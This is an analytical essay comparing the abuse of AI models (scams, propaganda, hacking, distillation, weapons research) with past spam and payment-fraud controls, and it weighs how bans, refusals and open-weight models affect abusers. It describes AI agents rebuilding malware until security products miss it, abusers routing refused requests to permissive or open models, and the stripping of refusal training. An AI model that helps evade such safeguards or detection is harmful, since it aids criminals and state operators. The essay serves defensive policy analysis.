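Safeguards against rare disasters are also hard to evaluate. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost £128 billion. The average annual cost is £1.28 billion, the same as British payment fraud in 2025. But British banks recorded about four million cases of fraud that year, so they can quickly see whether a new control helps. An AI company facing the 1% risk would have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster in ten years. If the risk were really 3%, it would still have a 74% chance, so the company could learn little about which risk it faced from ten years without a disaster.

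### Victims who don't know which model to blame

When a cardholder reports a strange payment, the bank gets an example to learn from. An AI company may get no such report, because someone who loses money to a fake investment fund may never find out that AI wrote the messages, let alone which company's AI.

Even experts may not be able to tell whether a request to an AI model is abusive. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that they had used AI, because their program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't think they had used its own model, Gemini, and didn't identify the model they had used. The company that supplied that model may still count the criminals' requests as harmless.

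AI companies partly make up for this with help from outsiders. Anthropic says its view of an influence operation "ends once it's live", so it relies on public research and other companies' data to learn what happened next. A tip from investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner led it to a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account that OpenAI found through a lead from Meta and that was writing for fake African news pages.

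Companies can also search the public internet for text their models wrote. OpenAI took seven tweets that ChatGPT had written in response to one prompt and found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. This works for propaganda, because the operator has to publish it, but not for private messages to a scam victim.

Security firms could help by sending suspicious programs to AI companies, which could check whether their models had written them. The firms would have to send the programs before the AI companies deleted their logs.

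### Abusers who don't need to make a profit

Spammers had to earn more than they spent, so even a small new cost could put some of them out of business. But governments can run operations at a loss. OpenAI banned an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. That person's reports described covert campaigns with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

Another ChatGPT user asked for help with proposals from Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, for covert interference in Africa. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, enough to buy 120,000 accounts at $5 each. Large AI labs can also easily afford fake accounts.

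Google hindered account merchants by raising their costs, but higher prices would hardly affect customers with large budgets. To hinder those customers, a provider has to make access scarce or the answers less useful. Still, a large budget doesn't guarantee success. Anthropic found that most of the content from the influence operations it investigated attracted little or no genuine engagement.

### When AI rebuilds the attacker's tools

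Spammers and account merchants needed people to figure out why a method had stopped working and to change it. Anthropic describes a Russian-linked espionage group that gave much of this work to AI. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If one had, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until it escaped detection, then prepared it for use. The human operators intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

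Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, who could once slow a group down by learning to detect its tools. It says attackers could now adapt faster than defenders "at least in theory". That qualification is sensible because Anthropic doesn't report how long each rebuild took.

The group was evading its victims' security software, not Anthropic's account checks. Others could use similar agents to test a provider's filters, but an attacker who does this with Claude gives Anthropic a chance to see the work. Gmail could not see a spammer rewriting messages on his own computer.

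AI could also make targeted attacks as cheap as spam. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled labour used to limit hackers to attacking valuable targets or running generic automated attacks. With AI agents, they could look for weaknesses in thousands of targets and make money even if few attacks succeed. This favours attackers unless defenders automate their work just as quickly.

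### Models that nobody can switch off

Someone who wants help with malware can use any model that is good enough, including an open-weight model on his own computers. A spammer, by contrast, has to get past Gmail's filter to reach a person who uses Gmail, and a card thief has to get past the bank that issued the card.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor or ban its users. Users can also often remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

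AISI compared open-weight models with the best closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar comparisons:

| Comparison | Open-weight models tested | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
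| Epoch AI, general capabilities, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

AISI's simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 before it stalled. The network had no active defenders, so the result may overstate what either model could do in a real attack. On the other hand, AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models.

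AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The gap may still be wider on unfamiliar problems. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8–10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4–6 months on those with public questions, perhaps because developers had prepared for the public questions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

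Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws, which is closer to what an attacker needs to do. Zhipu at first gave only selected security partners access to the model.

A model that is six months behind can still be dangerous. For roughly $1,000 per attack, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes.

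Attackers can also make up for part of a weaker model's disadvantage by letting it work for longer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites an open-weight DeepSeek model that beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

A ban may only set a hacker back to what the best closed models could do about six months earlier. That delay matters most just after a big advance, such as the one AISI saw in April 2026, because it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI warns that its results don't apply to other subjects, so we can't assume the same gap for biology.

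Illicit distillation may help keep the gap small. Zhipu collected hacking data from American models before it released GLM-5.3. Stopping distillers could therefore also limit what other abusers can download later.

### Do abusers really switch?

Some attackers switch to other AI models, but we rarely know whether bans or safeguards made them do it. Unit 42 investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek with an open-source program called Hermes Agent. IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the hacker had 460 targets and chose these tools after trying Claude and other models.

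The hacker may simply have preferred DeepSeek, so this case is weak evidence of displacement. He had barely used the American tools. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to test connections. The case came to light because his AI agent accidentally put its own files online.

Another group, which researchers suspect was Chinese, used open-source models to attack Taiwan's government and took more than 2,500 personnel records. It also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Dream, the security firm that found the operation, said the attackers had to do a lot of work to make the system effective. Nobody has shown that the group tried a closed model first.

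OpenAI has a clearer example of someone carrying on after a refusal. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found one of the campaign's hashtags spreading online on a small scale. The wider programme ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own computers, though those models may not have written this plan.

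The best evidence that safeguards cause switching comes from people who planned for refusals. The virologists' platform sent biology questions to more permissive models, and Anthropic found that its developers had written a test that failed if a question Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Zhipu also changed targets because of Claude Fable's safeguards.

But many abusers still want closed models. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, secretly relied on commercial ones. The bird flu researcher kept using Claude for weeks even though Anthropic's safeguards left only its weakest models available for the work. A Russian-speaking hacker tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, without success. People seem most likely to switch when a closed model refuses and an open one is good enough.

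### Seeing the plan and withholding the answer

AI companies may see an abuser's whole plan, whereas Gmail sees a scam email only after it is written, and a bank sees the payment but not the conversation that led to it. Anthropic found a French advertising agency using Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites. The network had published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic stopped its use of Claude before the sites had built a real audience.

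Abusers also tell AI models about their failures. The group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, then came back to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed.

A provider can also choose which help to give. The bird flu researcher mostly got clerical help with data and study design, which Anthropic considers much less useful than what its stronger models could have offered. In the Central African case, Claude wrote propaganda but refused to name real people as militants. The operator wanted them named so that security forces would act against them, but used anonymous sources instead after Claude refused. The refusal didn't stop the propaganda, but it may have protected those people.

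An AI company can restrict a dangerous capability to vetted users and still sell everyone else a useful product. Banks have less control over what criminals gain, because a thief can spend any payment that gets through. This control is probably the AI company's biggest advantage.

### Few suppliers and expensive requests

Anyone can run an email server, which is why blocklists and sender authentication took so long to spread. Training a leading AI model costs so much that only a few companies do it, as Goemans and colleagues point out. If those companies adopt the same safeguard, they can protect most of the strongest models, whereas sender authentication depended on millions of domain owners adopting it.

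Agreement among them would still leave out open-weight developers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of AI models for cyber risk don't appear to cover open ones. Restricting open models would also hurt some defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach.

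Heavy use of a closed model costs far more than sending spam. Renting a botnet to send 151 million messages would have cost about $12,000 in 2008. The 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's distillation campaign would have cost about $3 million at two cents each. That could deter a small operator, though probably not Alibaba.

Stolen API keys remove this obstacle. Anthropic describes an activist who attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys.

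High prices may also push abusers towards open models. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus.

### The closest match for each kind of abuse

| AI abuse | Closest historical case | Main mismatch | Who benefits |
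|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting free credits | Fake Google accounts | The provider can make each account less valuable by giving less credit | Provider |
| Paying with stolen cards | Online card fraud | The provider can stop service at once, but a shop can't recall a delivered parcel | Provider |
| Using stolen API keys | Stolen card numbers | The key's owner usually pays, so the provider has less reason to prevent theft | Abuser |
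| Reselling access | DDoS-for-hire services | Many customers pay through Chinese apps that Western companies can't cut off | Abuser |
| Illicit distillation | Bulk fake accounts on Twitter | The provider can withhold the reasoning that makes the accounts valuable | Provider |
| Scams and propaganda | Authorised payment scams | Victims can't tell the provider which account wrote the messages | Abuser |
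| Hacking | Botnets that survived the McColo shutdown | Nobody can disconnect a model that an attacker has downloaded | Abuser |
| Weapons research | Terrorist financing through banks | A bank may be able to freeze money later, but a provider can't take back a dangerous answer | Abuser |
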